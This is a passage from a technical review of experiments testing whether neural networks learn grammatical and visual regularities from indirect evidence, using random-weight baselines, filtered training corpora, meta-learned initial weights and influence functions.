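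The latents differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than individual words. In the random models, latents were active on only one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues could not say whether random layers merely preserve structure already in the text or also add some of their own. Their experiments with small artificial datasets gave some support to both possibilities.

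If a researcher finds a latent for *themselves* in an untrained transformer, the architecture did not supply that feature, because the latent reflects a word in the test sentences. A latent that was active whenever the subject was plural, even after a relative clause about someone singular, would be harder to explain by the input alone, because no single token determines whether it should be active. The researcher could also find the *themselves* latent in a network trained on filtered text and wrongly report that the feature had survived the filtering. Searching an untrained copy of the network first would prevent this mistake.

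The choice of random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues gave their replacement weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the resulting networks resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its real initial weights did. They suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. Networks randomized this way are a demanding comparison for testing whether a feature was learned, but a test of whether it was present before training should use the real initial weights.

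### A bias that appears only during training

Some architectural priors are invisible in an untrained network. The Deep Image Prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, introduced, is a method for repairing damaged pictures with a convolutional network that has never seen any other picture. The network starts with random weights and receives a fixed block of random numbers, z, as its input. An optimizer then adjusts the weights θ so that the output f<sub>θ</sub>(z) matches the damaged picture x₀:

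minimize ‖f<sub>θ</sub>(z) − x₀‖² over θ.

This can repair a picture because the network fits the parts that look natural much sooner than it fits the noise. If the experimenter stops training in time, the output is cleaner than the picture the network was trained to copy. Training to a perfect match would reproduce all the damage too, since the network has about two million weights, enough to reproduce almost any picture.

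Ulyanov and colleagues demonstrated this with four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the same photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. The network fitted the first two much faster than the last two. Scrambling moves the pixels without changing their colours, so the difference in speed between the intact and scrambled photographs must come from the arrangement of the pixels.

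The Deep Image Prior can also enlarge pictures. Many large pictures shrink to the same small one, so something other than the small picture must determine which large one the method chooses. Ulyanov and colleagues measured quality in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher value means a closer match to the original. When they enlarged a standard set of pictures fourfold, the Deep Image Prior scored 29.90, against 28.43 for bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that blends neighbouring pixels. A network trained on a large collection of pictures scored 32.10. Ulyanov and colleagues thought the results looked close to those of trained networks, but the method closed only about 40 percent of the gap in decibels between bicubic interpolation and the trained network.

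On noisy pictures, the network scored 29.22 after 1,800 steps, or 31.00 when its outputs were averaged over steps and across two runs. Two older denoising methods that need no training scored 30.26 and 31.42. An architecture can therefore supply roughly as much knowledge of photographs as a carefully designed formula.

The "untrained" network has no training set, but it has learned from one damaged picture, which is indirect evidence about the undamaged one. Its general prior favours smooth regions and repeated textures, so it can continue a pattern across a gap, but Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to fill in a missing face.

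*Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) attributes the success of such methods to both the architecture and the choice of optimization procedure, including early stopping. In one example, a picture damaged by compression looked best after about 2,400 steps, and by 50,000 the network had begun to reproduce the damage. Filling in a large gap was also sensitive to the step size. To isolate the architecture's effect, an experimenter should therefore keep the optimizer and stopping rule fixed and change only the network. When Ulyanov and colleagues tried several designs on the same gap, deeper networks filled it better, but adding connections that skip over layers made the result much worse.

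### Training on noise or unrelated data

Training might also create a feature regardless of what the data contain. To test for this, an experimenter can train the network on noise, or on data unrelated to the target. If the feature is absent before training but appears after training on noise, the architecture, optimizer and objective together produced it. If it appears only after training on structured data, the data probably contributed.

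Data unrelated to the target are hard to find. Photographs for object recognition are not labeled with the number of objects, but some show flocks of birds or rows of bottles. Cho and colleagues used several alternatives, including photographs with shuffled labels and artificial pictures ranging from noise to patterns generated by small computer programs.

Researchers examined whether a network represents the number of dots and the proportion of white dots along different directions in its activations. Training on photographs moved these directions further apart. The same happened when the network learned from photographs without labels, and when it learned from structured artificial pictures. Learning to separate the two quantities therefore does not require natural photographs or object labels. But structured artificial pictures may contain indirect evidence, such as repeated shapes, so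 this result does not show that the architecture supplies the separation.

### Changing the architecture

Testing for an architectural prior, by definition, means comparing architectures trained on the same data. Researchers have done this with networks that learn to form English questions. Cho and colleagues repeated their measurement on 12 image networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and found that training on photographs separated number from proportion in all of them. Because such different designs share this result, it gives no reason to credit any one of them, though they could all share a bias.

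Comparing final scores can miss a prior, because architectures that learn at different speeds may end up equally good. So it helps to measure how many examples each architecture needs to reach a given score. But this number can depend heavily on the initial weights. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network with specially prepared initial weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary initial weights needed about 20,000.

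Those initial weights came from meta-learning, a procedure that trains a network on many small tasks to find a good starting point for learning new ones. Bencomo and colleagues used it to ask whether different architectures could acquire the same inductive bias. They meta-trained 430 models of four types:

- multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next;
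- convolutional networks;
- LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory;
- transformers, which can compare all the items in a sequence at once.

In each round, a network with initial weights θ receives a few examples of a task and takes a single training step:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L<sub>train</sub>(θ).

Here ∇L<sub>train</sub>(θ) gives the direction in which the error on the examples grows fastest, and α sets the size and direction of the step for each weight separately. The procedure then measures the error of θ′ on new examples from the same task and adjusts θ and α to reduce that error. Over thousands of rounds, the initial weights come to reflect what the tasks have in common.

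In the simplest experiment, the networks learned concepts such as "red and striped" from a few labelled objects. With five examples, average accuracy across architectures and two ways of presenting the objects ranged from 64 to 73 percent with random initial weights and from 82 to 86 percent with learned ones. With 15 examples, the range was 5 points wide with random initial weights and 1 point wide with learned ones, so here the learned weights nearly removed the effect of architecture.

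The differences did not disappear in a harder task with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 characters and then had to identify new ones, so guessing would give 5 percent. The scores are percentages of characters that the networks of Bencomo and colleagues identified correctly:

| Architecture | Random initial weights, 200 steps | Learned from all training alphabets | Learned from ancient alphabets only |
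|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional network | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

With random weights, the transformer did far worse than the convolutional network. With learned weights, it scored within about 5 points of the convolutional network and well above that network's score with random weights. Bencomo and colleagues' statement that meta-learning considerably narrowed the gap between architectures holds for only three of them. The LSTM improved so little that the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 65 points to 69.

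The architecture mattered more when the initial weights came from less varied tasks. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34. Weight sharing gives the convolutional network something useful that the transformer has to learn from the alphabets, and the transformer apparently did not learn it well enough from the ancient ones alone.

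In a third task, the networks had to infer a modulus, the number you divide by to get a remainder, from noisy examples. All four architectures did reasonably well when they were meta-trained on odd moduli and tested on even ones in the same range. All four failed badly when they were meta-trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40. After ten training steps, one LSTM had an average squared error of 113 when it started from learned weights and 22 when it started from random ones, even though its examples covered every possible input. LSTMs kept fitting curves that resembled the moduli from meta-training, so the learned prior overrode the evidence.

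Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except where a network has to generalize well beyond its meta-learning tasks. Their design doesn't quite isolate the initial weights, because meta-learning also set the step sizes, while the networks with random weights used a standard optimizer. The meta-learned weights were also shaped by thousands of tasks, so they are not an alternative to learning from data.

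A withheld-evidence experiment should start from random weights, because a pretrained network's weights may carry a prior from unfiltered data, including direct evidence for the target. Even random initial weights can matter when two networks share them, as in subliminal learning, where one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

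## Grammar learned without direct examples

Comparing architectures and initial weights can help locate a prior. To test for indirect generalization, experimenters have to change the training data, and they have done this most often with grammar. Parsers can find most constructions automatically, and linguists have theories about which constructions are related, so experimenters can predict which ones might provide indirect evidence for a construction missing from the data.

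### Fifteen filters and two architectures

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*. The paper is also a chapter of Jumelet's thesis and the source of the reflexive filter described earlier. The team wrote 15 filters and applied each separately to a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. They tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, and the filters targeted 31 of those sets.

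Some filters removed an entire structure. One deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The remaining text still had prepositional phrases after verbs ("She drew a sketch of lights") and simple subjects agreeing with their verbs, so a network could get the deleted structure right by combining the two. Other filters, like the one for *those books* mentioned earlier, used word lists, so the network had to learn from other sentences that a listed noun such as *oases* is plural.

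They trained LSTMs and transformers of almost equal size, with about 67 or 68 million weights each. With five sets of initial weights for each of 16 corpora (the full one and 15 filtered ones), this came to 160 networks. The averages below are from Jumelet's thesis:

| | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new Wikipedia text | 53.56 | 47.13 |
| Accuracy on all BLiMP sets (%) | 70.4 | 71.9 |
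| Accuracy on the sets a filter targeted (%) | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| Change due to filtering, targeted sets (points) | −5.41 | −4.62 |
| Change due to filtering, all sets (points) | −0.39 | +0.03 |

Filtering lowered accuracy by about five points on the targeted sets and by almost nothing on BLiMP as a whole, so the deleted sentences had been helping specifically on the targeted sets. Still, with chance at 50 percent, the LSTMs kept about 76 percent of their above-chance performance on those sets, and the transformers about 80 percent.

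These averages include some large losses. When the training data had no prepositional phrases in subjects, the LSTMs lost 23 points on the matching test and the transformers lost 8. When another filter removed sentences like "Only Bill would ever complain", in which *only* makes *ever* acceptable, the LSTMs lost 7 points and the transformers lost 29. Patil and colleagues concluded that the two architectures generalize equally well because their average losses did not differ significantly. But those averages combine large differences in opposite directions, so their similarity is weak evidence that the architectures generalize in the same way.

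Yang and colleagues ran an experiment on the old argument that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar from it alone. They also found that removing direct evidence had limited effects, which varied with the construction and the architecture. Removing it sometimes seemed to help, and they suggest that deleting complicated sentences may have made the rest of the corpus easier to learn from.

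### Better prediction without better generalization

Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the network was, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The transformers predicted text clearly better, but this did not help them much on the filtered constructions.

One likely reason is that perplexity averages over every word in the text, and very few words depend on these constructions. A network that gets better at predicting names, dates and stock phrases will have lower perplexity even if it doesn't improve at agreement. The transformers' advantage does seem to come from other text, because the LSTMs had lower perplexity on the BLiMP test sentences. Patil and colleagues suggest that transformers are better at memorizing the structure of their training data. They compared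 only two architectures at one size, though, so a bigger transformer that predicts text much better might also generalize better.

Both architectures retained most of the targeted abilities, so these are less likely to have depended on a peculiarity of one architecture, such as the LSTM's running memory. A bias that both share could still be responsible. Both process text from left to right, represent each word as a list of numbers, and learned to predict the next word with the same optimizer. Any of these might favour a rule that treats *oases* like other plural nouns over one that treats it as a special case.

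In another chapter, Jumelet looked inside some LSTMs to find out what they relied on, since accuracy scores don't show this. Words like *any* and *ever* are negative polarity items. "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. These words are acceptable, roughly, in what linguists call downward monotone environments, where a general statement implies a more specific one. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies that she didn't eat chocolate cookies, but "Mary ate cookies" doesn't imply that she ate chocolate ones.

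Jumelet removed every sentence with a negative polarity item from the corpus and trained new LSTMs. A simple classifier could still detect downward monotone environments from their activations. For other networks, he removed these items from only one type of environment, and he concluded that the networks used a general notion of monotonicity to judge the items there. This is a plausible mechanism for indirect generalization, because the networks could learn about monotonicity, and about where *any* and *ever* normally go, from the remaining text. The mechanism evidently has limits, since the transformers did so badly when trained without examples of *ever* with *only*.

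For some filters, it is hard to say what indirect evidence the networks could have used. English speakers reject "No actor arrived at at most six lakes", and one filter removed sentences with quantifiers like *at most* and *at least* after verbs. Patil and colleagues had no clear idea which remaining sentences could teach the restriction, but they report that networks handled it without the deleted ones. They suggest that some generalizations come from very indirect evidence. A prior or a weakness in the test could produce the same result.

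### A beautiful five days

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied a single odd construction much more closely. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", which puts *a* before a plural noun and the adjective before the number. A search of a 100-million-word corpus found only 2,448 examples of this rare construction, in about 0.02 percent of utterances.

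Misra and Mahowald trained transformers on the full corpus and on a version without those examples. They replaced the deleted text with more of the remaining text so that every network trained on the same number of tokens. The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each had four corrupted versions. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three left out the article, the adjective and the number respectively. A network got an item right only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions.

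The score was not the plain probability, because deleting text changes how common individual words are. For a phrase C of |C| tokens, they used

SLOR(C) = (1/|C|) × log [ p<sub>m</sub>(C | preceding words) / p<sub>u</sub>(C) ],

where p<sub>m</sub> is the network's probability and p<sub>u</sub> is the probability based only on how often each token occurs. A positive value means that the network finds the phrase more likely than its separate words would suggest.

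Networks trained on the full corpus got about 70 percent of the items right, and those that had never seen the construction got 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25 percent, or (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same correct phrase. If the five scores were random, that phrase would score highest one time in five, so chance is closer to 20 percent. The networks that never saw the construction are far above either figure, but using 20 percent reduces the share they retained of the full-corpus networks' above-chance performance from 64 to 54 percent.

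Simple word counts do not explain the result. Models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0 percent, presumably because at least one corrupted version always contained strings of words that were more common than those in the original.

Misra and Mahowald also replaced the 2,448 examples with scrambled versions, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Networks trained on this corpus scored 37 percent on the matching test for the scrambled order and about 43 percent on the real construction, which they had never seen. They had direct evidence only for the scrambled order, so something else must have favoured the real one. It could be the rest of the English text, or conceivably a prior that happens to suit English.

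Leakage is a concern with such a rare construction. In the last sample the researchers checked by hand, the search found 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed probably contained a typing error. To allow for the possibility that it had missed 300, they replaced 300 examples with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that 300 stray examples cannot teach a word order. This control may be too lenient, because a network could learn more from 300 examples of an order that the rest of English supports than from 300 of an order that the rest of English contradicts.

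### Removing the related constructions as well

If the networks learned "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, removing those too should make it less likely. Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates:

- Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", with another determiner in place of *a* (15,781 cases). A network might learn that *a* can replace *the* here as it does elsewhere.
- Phrases like "a few plums" (55,373 cases), in which *a* also comes before a plural noun.
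- These phrases together with sentences like "6 months is a long time", which treat a plural measurement as singular (62,744 cases).
- Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after *a* or *an* (571,874 cases). In the original corpus, adjectives were almost 15 times as common there.

They trained new networks without each of these, and also without the target construction. As a control, they removed 571,874 utterances at random but kept all the related phrases.

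Removing phrases with *the* made almost no difference. Removing phrases like "a few plums", with or without the singular measurements, clearly lowered the scores, as did balancing adjectives and numbers. Misra and Mahowald found that removing phenomena such as singular measurements made the unseen phrases 36.5 percent less likely on average. The random deletion did much less harm, so losing text does not by itself explain the drops. The effects were also smaller when the networks had seen the target construction, as expected if direct evidence can substitute for indirect evidence.

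This second step can separate a target-specific prior from indirect generalization, which the original filter could not do. A network with a strong prior for "a beautiful five days" wouldn't need phrases like "a few plums", but one that had generalized from those phrases should get worse without them, and these networks did. The experimenters named the phrases in advance and gave a grammatical reason for each, which makes the drop harder to dismiss as an accident. The result does not rule out a general bias that helps the network learn from such phrases.

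This step measured the average SLOR of the correct phrases, not accuracy. A lower SLOR means that a network rated "a beautiful five days" as less likely, but its corrupted versions may have become less likely too. If so, the network might still score the correct phrase higher just as often. The effect of balancing adjectives and numbers is also ambiguous, because it appeared in a model that predicts each word from the previous three. The two tests on measurements had little effect on that model, so they are better evidence that the transformers learned something more abstract.

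An experimenter can only remove the related constructions they think of. Dai and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by looking for indirect evidence with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a network's output.

### Reversing the evidence

Experimenters can also alter indirect evidence without deleting it. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, using sentences like "She gave the dog a bone" and "She gave a bone to the dog". Both are grammatical, but English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. Most would choose "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" over "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". The same tendency appears in many other English constructions, which could provide indirect evidence for the preference in these sentences.

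Yao and colleagues trained transformers on about 88 million words and tested them on 2,000 pairs of dative sentences. They measured how a network's preference for the "gave the dog a bone" order changed as the recipient (the dog) got longer relative to the thing given (the bone). A more negative slope in this relationship means the network more strongly prefers to put the shorter phrase first.

| Training corpus | Slope |
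|---|---|
| Full corpus | −0.174 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.081 |
| Every dative in the opposite order | −0.012 (not significant) |
| No datives | −0.048 |
| No verbs followed by two phrases of this kind | −0.056 |
| As in the previous row, with shorter phrases first in every sentence | −0.064 |
| The same, with phrases in random order | −0.017 (not significant) |
| The same, with longer phrases first | 0.010 (not significant) |
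| The same, with longer phrases first and the main word of each phrase last | 0.055 |

Removing all datives made the preference much weaker but did not eliminate it. The slope fell to 28 percent of its original size, while the correlation between length and preference weakened less, from −0.43 to −0.24. Removing similar constructions, such as "sprayed the paint on the wall", made little further difference.

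Networks trained on every dative in both orders had a stronger preference than networks trained on no datives, even though their direct evidence favored neither order. Perhaps a network has to learn both forms before it can apply a general preference to them, which would make the datives building stones in Lorenz's sense.

The last four rows are the best evidence about the source of the preference. All these networks had the same architecture and none was trained on a dative, yet their preferences followed the word order of the other sentences in their training data, and one group preferred longer phrases first. The preference for short phrases first almost disappeared in networks trained on random word order. A strong architectural bias towards short phrases first should have survived that training. However, the rearranged corpora are very strange English, so the networks' judgments of normal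 sentences may be less reliable. Yao and colleagues found that poor learning in general didn't fully explain the pattern, because networks trained with longer phrases first had lower perplexity on their own kind of text than those trained on random order, but a weaker preference for short phrases first.

They also looked for a preference for mentioning living things first. The full-data networks showed no significant preference overall, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it survived after training data was removed.

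### Learning what not to say

What is missing from a corpus can also be indirect evidence. Most English verbs that take an object can be passive, but a few, such as "last", cannot. "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. No ordinary corpus labels the second sentence as wrong. A learner can't reject every passive it hasn't encountered, because English speakers accept sentences that few of them have heard, such as "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". The exceptions also vary between languages, so an innate list could not explain them all.

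*Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) found that the language model GPT-2 closely matched human judgments of such passives, and that a verb's acceptability in the passive correlated with how often it appeared in the passive. The correlation could have had another cause, because verbs that are rarely passive also tend to describe events that do not affect anything, as *last* does. The model might have learned the restriction from either property.

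Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, changed the training corpus to separate the effect of a verb's frequency in the passive from the effect of its meaning. They first trained networks on about 100 million words, and the networks' judgments correlated at 0.9 with those of English speakers. They then took a verb that normally allows the passive and made its passives much rarer, to test whether frequency alone would make them less acceptable. In another corpus, they replaced the subjects and objects of a verb that resists the passive with those of a verb that allows it, so that the first verb seemed to describe an event with more effect on its object. Finally, they added an invented verb that occurred only in active sentences, and varied how often it appeared and in what contexts.

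Leong and Linzen found that frequency and meaning each affected whether networks accepted a verb in the passive, and they found no sign that one effect depended on the other. Neither accounted for the whole difference between normal verbs and exceptions, so the training text must contain other clues.

### When indirect evidence fails

Oba and colleagues got much less encouraging results in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added sentences with invented words to a corpus of 16 million words and tested whether networks learned how to use those words. Suppose the test is whether a network prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". They inserted one of three kinds of sentence:

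- direct evidence, which is the correct test sentence itself;
- lexically indirect evidence, with the same structure but different words, such as "wug is painting herself";
- syntactically indirect evidence, with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work".

Each inserted sentence appeared up to 100 times. There were seven kinds of test, covering agreement and whether a verb takes an object.

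Direct evidence generally worked, though slowly for reflexives. Lexically indirect evidence worked in only about half of the tests and took more repetitions. Syntactically indirect evidence rarely worked. In the test of verbs that need an object, accuracy fell sharply as the network saw more sentences of the form "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where the object of *wug* is *what*. Oba and colleagues think the network learned only that nothing came after *wug*, and so treated it as a verb that needs no object.

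That test was also unusual because the networks were right about 90 percent of the time before they had seen the invented verb. They evidently favoured sentences with an object for some other reason, so a high score there wouldn't show that they had learned anything about *wug*.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments test whether networks can learn different things. "A beautiful five days" is an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar words, and other English constructions provide evidence that it is acceptable. But nothing in English determines whether a wug is male or female. The network has to learn this arbitrary fact from the few sentences that contain the word, and knowing grammar helps only if the network can work out what those sentences imply.

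The studies also define indirect evidence differently. "Wug is painting herself" contains the agreement being tested, between *wug* and a feminine reflexive. It would count as direct evidence for a construction under most of the filters described above, but Oba and colleagues call it lexically indirect because its other words differ. When their models fail with such sentences, they are therefore failing to extend direct evidence about a word to a new sentence.

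Another of their experiments supports this reading. In the main tests, plural invented words had no ending, so a network had to infer from context that *wug* was plural. When Oba and colleagues added an *-s*, accuracy on pairs like "this wug" and "these wug" rose from 47 to 80.5 percent before the networks had seen any sentence with the new word. It was about 90 percent when the invented words were spelled from ordinary pieces of English. The networks had learned the agreement rule for *-s* from other nouns and could apply it to a word they had never seen, even though they were poor at inferring a new word's properties from scattered clues.

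The studies also provided very different amounts of evidence. Misra and Mahowald's corpus contained more than 55,000 phrases like "a few plums", in which many different nouns followed *a few*. Oba and colleagues inserted at most 100 copies of a sentence into a corpus about a sixth of the size. Repeating a sentence is probably less useful than varying it. When Misra and Mahowald divided the 2,448 examples of their construction in half, networks trained on the half with more varied wording gave higher scores to new examples. An obvious next experiment would be to insert 100 different sentences about each wug.

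The words in a filtered corpus also keep their other associations. If a filter deletes reflexives after relative clauses, *Mary* and *herself* still occur near each other in thousands of other sentences, and a network might choose *herself* because of that association rather than the grammatical relation between them. Oba and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented words, which have no such associations. Some of what networks still get right after filtering may depend on these associations, and models that only count short strings of words can help reveal this. Those models did well on *wanna* but got every item wrong on "a beautiful five days", so a network that still handles the latter after filtering gives much better evidence of grammatical generalization than one with an equally good score on *wanna*.

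## Which training sentences carry the indirect evidence

If a model still learns a feature after its direct examples are removed, and the experimenter can rule out leakage, a faulty test and a prior specific to that feature, then some of the remaining sentences helped, but the result doesn't show which ones. Deleting related phrases, as Misra and Mahowald did, tests only the candidates someone has already thought of.

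Dai and colleagues trained the network once, then used influence functions to estimate how deleting each sentence from the corpus would change it. Measuring these effects directly would mean retraining the network without each sentence in turn. The corpus had 2.4 million sentences and a typical training run took 23 hours on one processor, so testing every sentence that way would take more than 6,000 years.

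### How an influence function works

Let θ̂ stand for the trained network's weights and f for whatever the experimenter wants to explain, such as the network's error on a set of minimal pairs. If θ̂<sub>−i</sub> stands for the weights after training without sentence i, the estimate is

f(θ̂<sub>−i</sub>) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) q<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>i</sub>.

The terms on the right are these:

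- N is the number of training sentences.
- g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the network's loss on sentence i, a list of numbers showing how that loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
- q is the same kind of list for f.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how its gradient changes as the weights move.

The formula comes from changing the weight of sentence i in the training loss by a small amount ε. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero. The change adds ε g<sub>i</sub> to the gradient, and the network's weights have to shift by −ε H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>i</sub> to bring it back to zero. Deleting the sentence means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying the resulting shift by q gives the change in f.

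For example, suppose a network has a single weight, its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each is half the squared distance between the number and the weight. Training sets the weight to the average, 5. Deleting the 9 would lower it to 3, a change of −2. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the formula gives −4/3, or about −1.3. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in how much one example counts to deleting it completely. With a thousand numbers, the estimate would be off by only 0.1 percent.

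The formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the loss's lowest point. This example meets both assumptions, but real networks usually violate them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that a network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that researchers rarely train networks to convergence. Dai and colleagues, for instance, trained for 40 passes through the corpus but analysed each network at the point where it predicted new text best, which was after 14 to 17 passes.

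Even knowing the exact effect of deleting one training sentence might not be very useful. If a thousand sentences provide the same evidence, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, though deleting all of them could keep the network from learning the feature. Variation between training runs can also easily hide the effect of one deletion.

H is also too large to compute. For a network with 67 million weights, it would have about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> entries, so researchers approximate it layer by layer and add a small constant to make it invertible. Dai and colleagues therefore treat an influence score as measuring how the trained network's preferences would respond if a sentence counted slightly more, and don't claim that it predicts the result of retraining. Experimenters can still use the scores to choose candidate sentences to delete as a group.

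### Deleting the most influential sentences

Dai and colleagues did this for the 15 constructions that Patil and colleagues had filtered, using the same Wikipedia corpus. They trained five transformers, each with 67 million weights, on the full corpus and scored every training sentence for each construction.

Accuracy on minimal pairs cannot serve as f because it changes only when a pair switches between wrong and right, which leaves no useful gradient. They used −log σ(m) instead, where m is the margin between the two sentences and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This quantity falls smoothly as the margin grows, and it gives more weight to pairs the network gets wrong or barely gets right. A pair with a margin of 5 has about a seventy-fifth of the weight in the gradient of a pair with a margin of zero.

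For each construction, they set aside the sentences that matched the direct-evidence filter, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 percent of the corpus), and retrained each network from its original starting weights. In separate runs, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words, or the 60,000 whose vocabulary overlapped most with that of the test pairs. They tested the networks on pairs they had not used for scoring.

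Deleting the influential sentences did more damage than deleting the random ones for all 15 constructions in all five networks. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Average accuracies for eight of the constructions, in percent, were:

| Construction | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without sentences sharing vocabulary | Without influential sentences |
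|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights" | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| *Those* agreeing with its noun | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| *Ever* after *only* | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| Reflexive agreement across a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
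| *Ever* in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |

The largest drops in accuracy are the least convincing. A network that had lost a rule and was guessing would score 50 percent, but accuracy fell below that for five of the 15 constructions, in one case to 3.7 percent. On those five, the networks chose the ungrammatical sentence more often than the grammatical one, which losing the rule would not explain by itself.

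The way Dai and colleagues chose the sentences could produce this drop by itself. They deleted the sentences that most strengthened the network's preference for the correct answers, for whatever reason, so the remaining text favours those answers less. The same procedure could presumably weaken a network's preference for "We met on Tuesday" over "We met on Wednesday", though no rule of English favours Tuesday. Testing on new pairs helps only a little, because they come from the same templates. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that where a network has not properly learned a construction, the deletion may only shift its preferences about the templates. Running the procedure on some arbitrary preferences would show how large a drop to expect when no rule is involved.

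The drops were largest where the full-data networks were weakest. For the seven constructions on which those networks scored above 85 percent, the median extra loss was 7.7 points, and accuracy never fell below 78 percent. For the other eight, the median extra loss was about 29 points. The headline figure of 12 points therefore combines moderate losses on constructions the networks had learned with much larger changes in preferences that may never have reflected a rule.

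The influential sentences were at least specific to their construction. Deleting them lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points compared with training on the full corpus, while deleting another construction's influential sentences lowered it by a median of only 0.3. If the sentences had only been useful for learning English in general, deleting them would have lowered accuracy by similar amounts on all the constructions.

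Dai and colleagues kept the direct evidence in the corpus throughout these experiments, so they never removed both direct and indirect evidence together, which would best separate a target-specific prior from indirect generalization. They showed that some sentences outside the filter affect a network that also has direct evidence, but a network without direct evidence might rely on different sentences.

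### What the influential sentences have in common

If the influential sentences taught the construction, they should resemble it grammatically. Each filter consists of several conditions, so Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural ones each sentence met. Across the 11 constructions where they could make this comparison, the influential sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones, with a range from 1.3 to 62. Shared vocabulary mattered much less, since the influential sentences scored only 15 to 33 percent higher than the random ones on a standard measure of word overlap with the test pairs.

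One test pair contrasts "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her" with the same sentence ending in *herself*. One of the most influential sentences for this construction was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." It doesn't match the filter because *him* is the object of *confronts*, which is outside the *that* clause. But *him* presumably refers to Warren, the subject of a different clause, just as *her* can refer to Carla. Such a sentence could plausibly help a network learn when English uses an ordinary pronoun instead of a reflexive.

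The measure is cruder than this example suggests. For *ever* after *only*, the single structural condition is that the sentence contains the word *only*. For *those* and its noun, the sentence must contain a word like *those*, which also counts cases like "those products" that the filter's word list missed. A high score can therefore reflect one shared word or a filter that was too narrow. Since nobody checked the influential sentences by hand for leakage, it is hard to say how much of the 4.7 comes from sentences less closely related to the construction.

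Related constructions also shared influential sentences. Two random sets of 60,000 sentences would share about 2.5 percent. The influential sets overlapped by 5.8 percent on average for constructions from different grammatical categories and by 11.7 percent for those from the same category. The overlap reached 38 percent for "those books" and "those gray books", and deleting the influential sentences for either construction lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

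Before filtering, direct evidence made up a median of 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1 percent. The share was low partly because there is so little direct evidence. The filter for reflexives after relative clauses, for example, matches about 240 sentences in the whole corpus, which could make up at most about 0.4 percent of the 60,000. Only five constructions had enough direct evidence to fill the list, and for those the share was between 13 and 34 percent. Direct evidence was also concentrated at the very top of the ranking. For verb agreement across a relative clause, it made up 15 percent of the top 60,000 sentences but 66 percent of the top 100.

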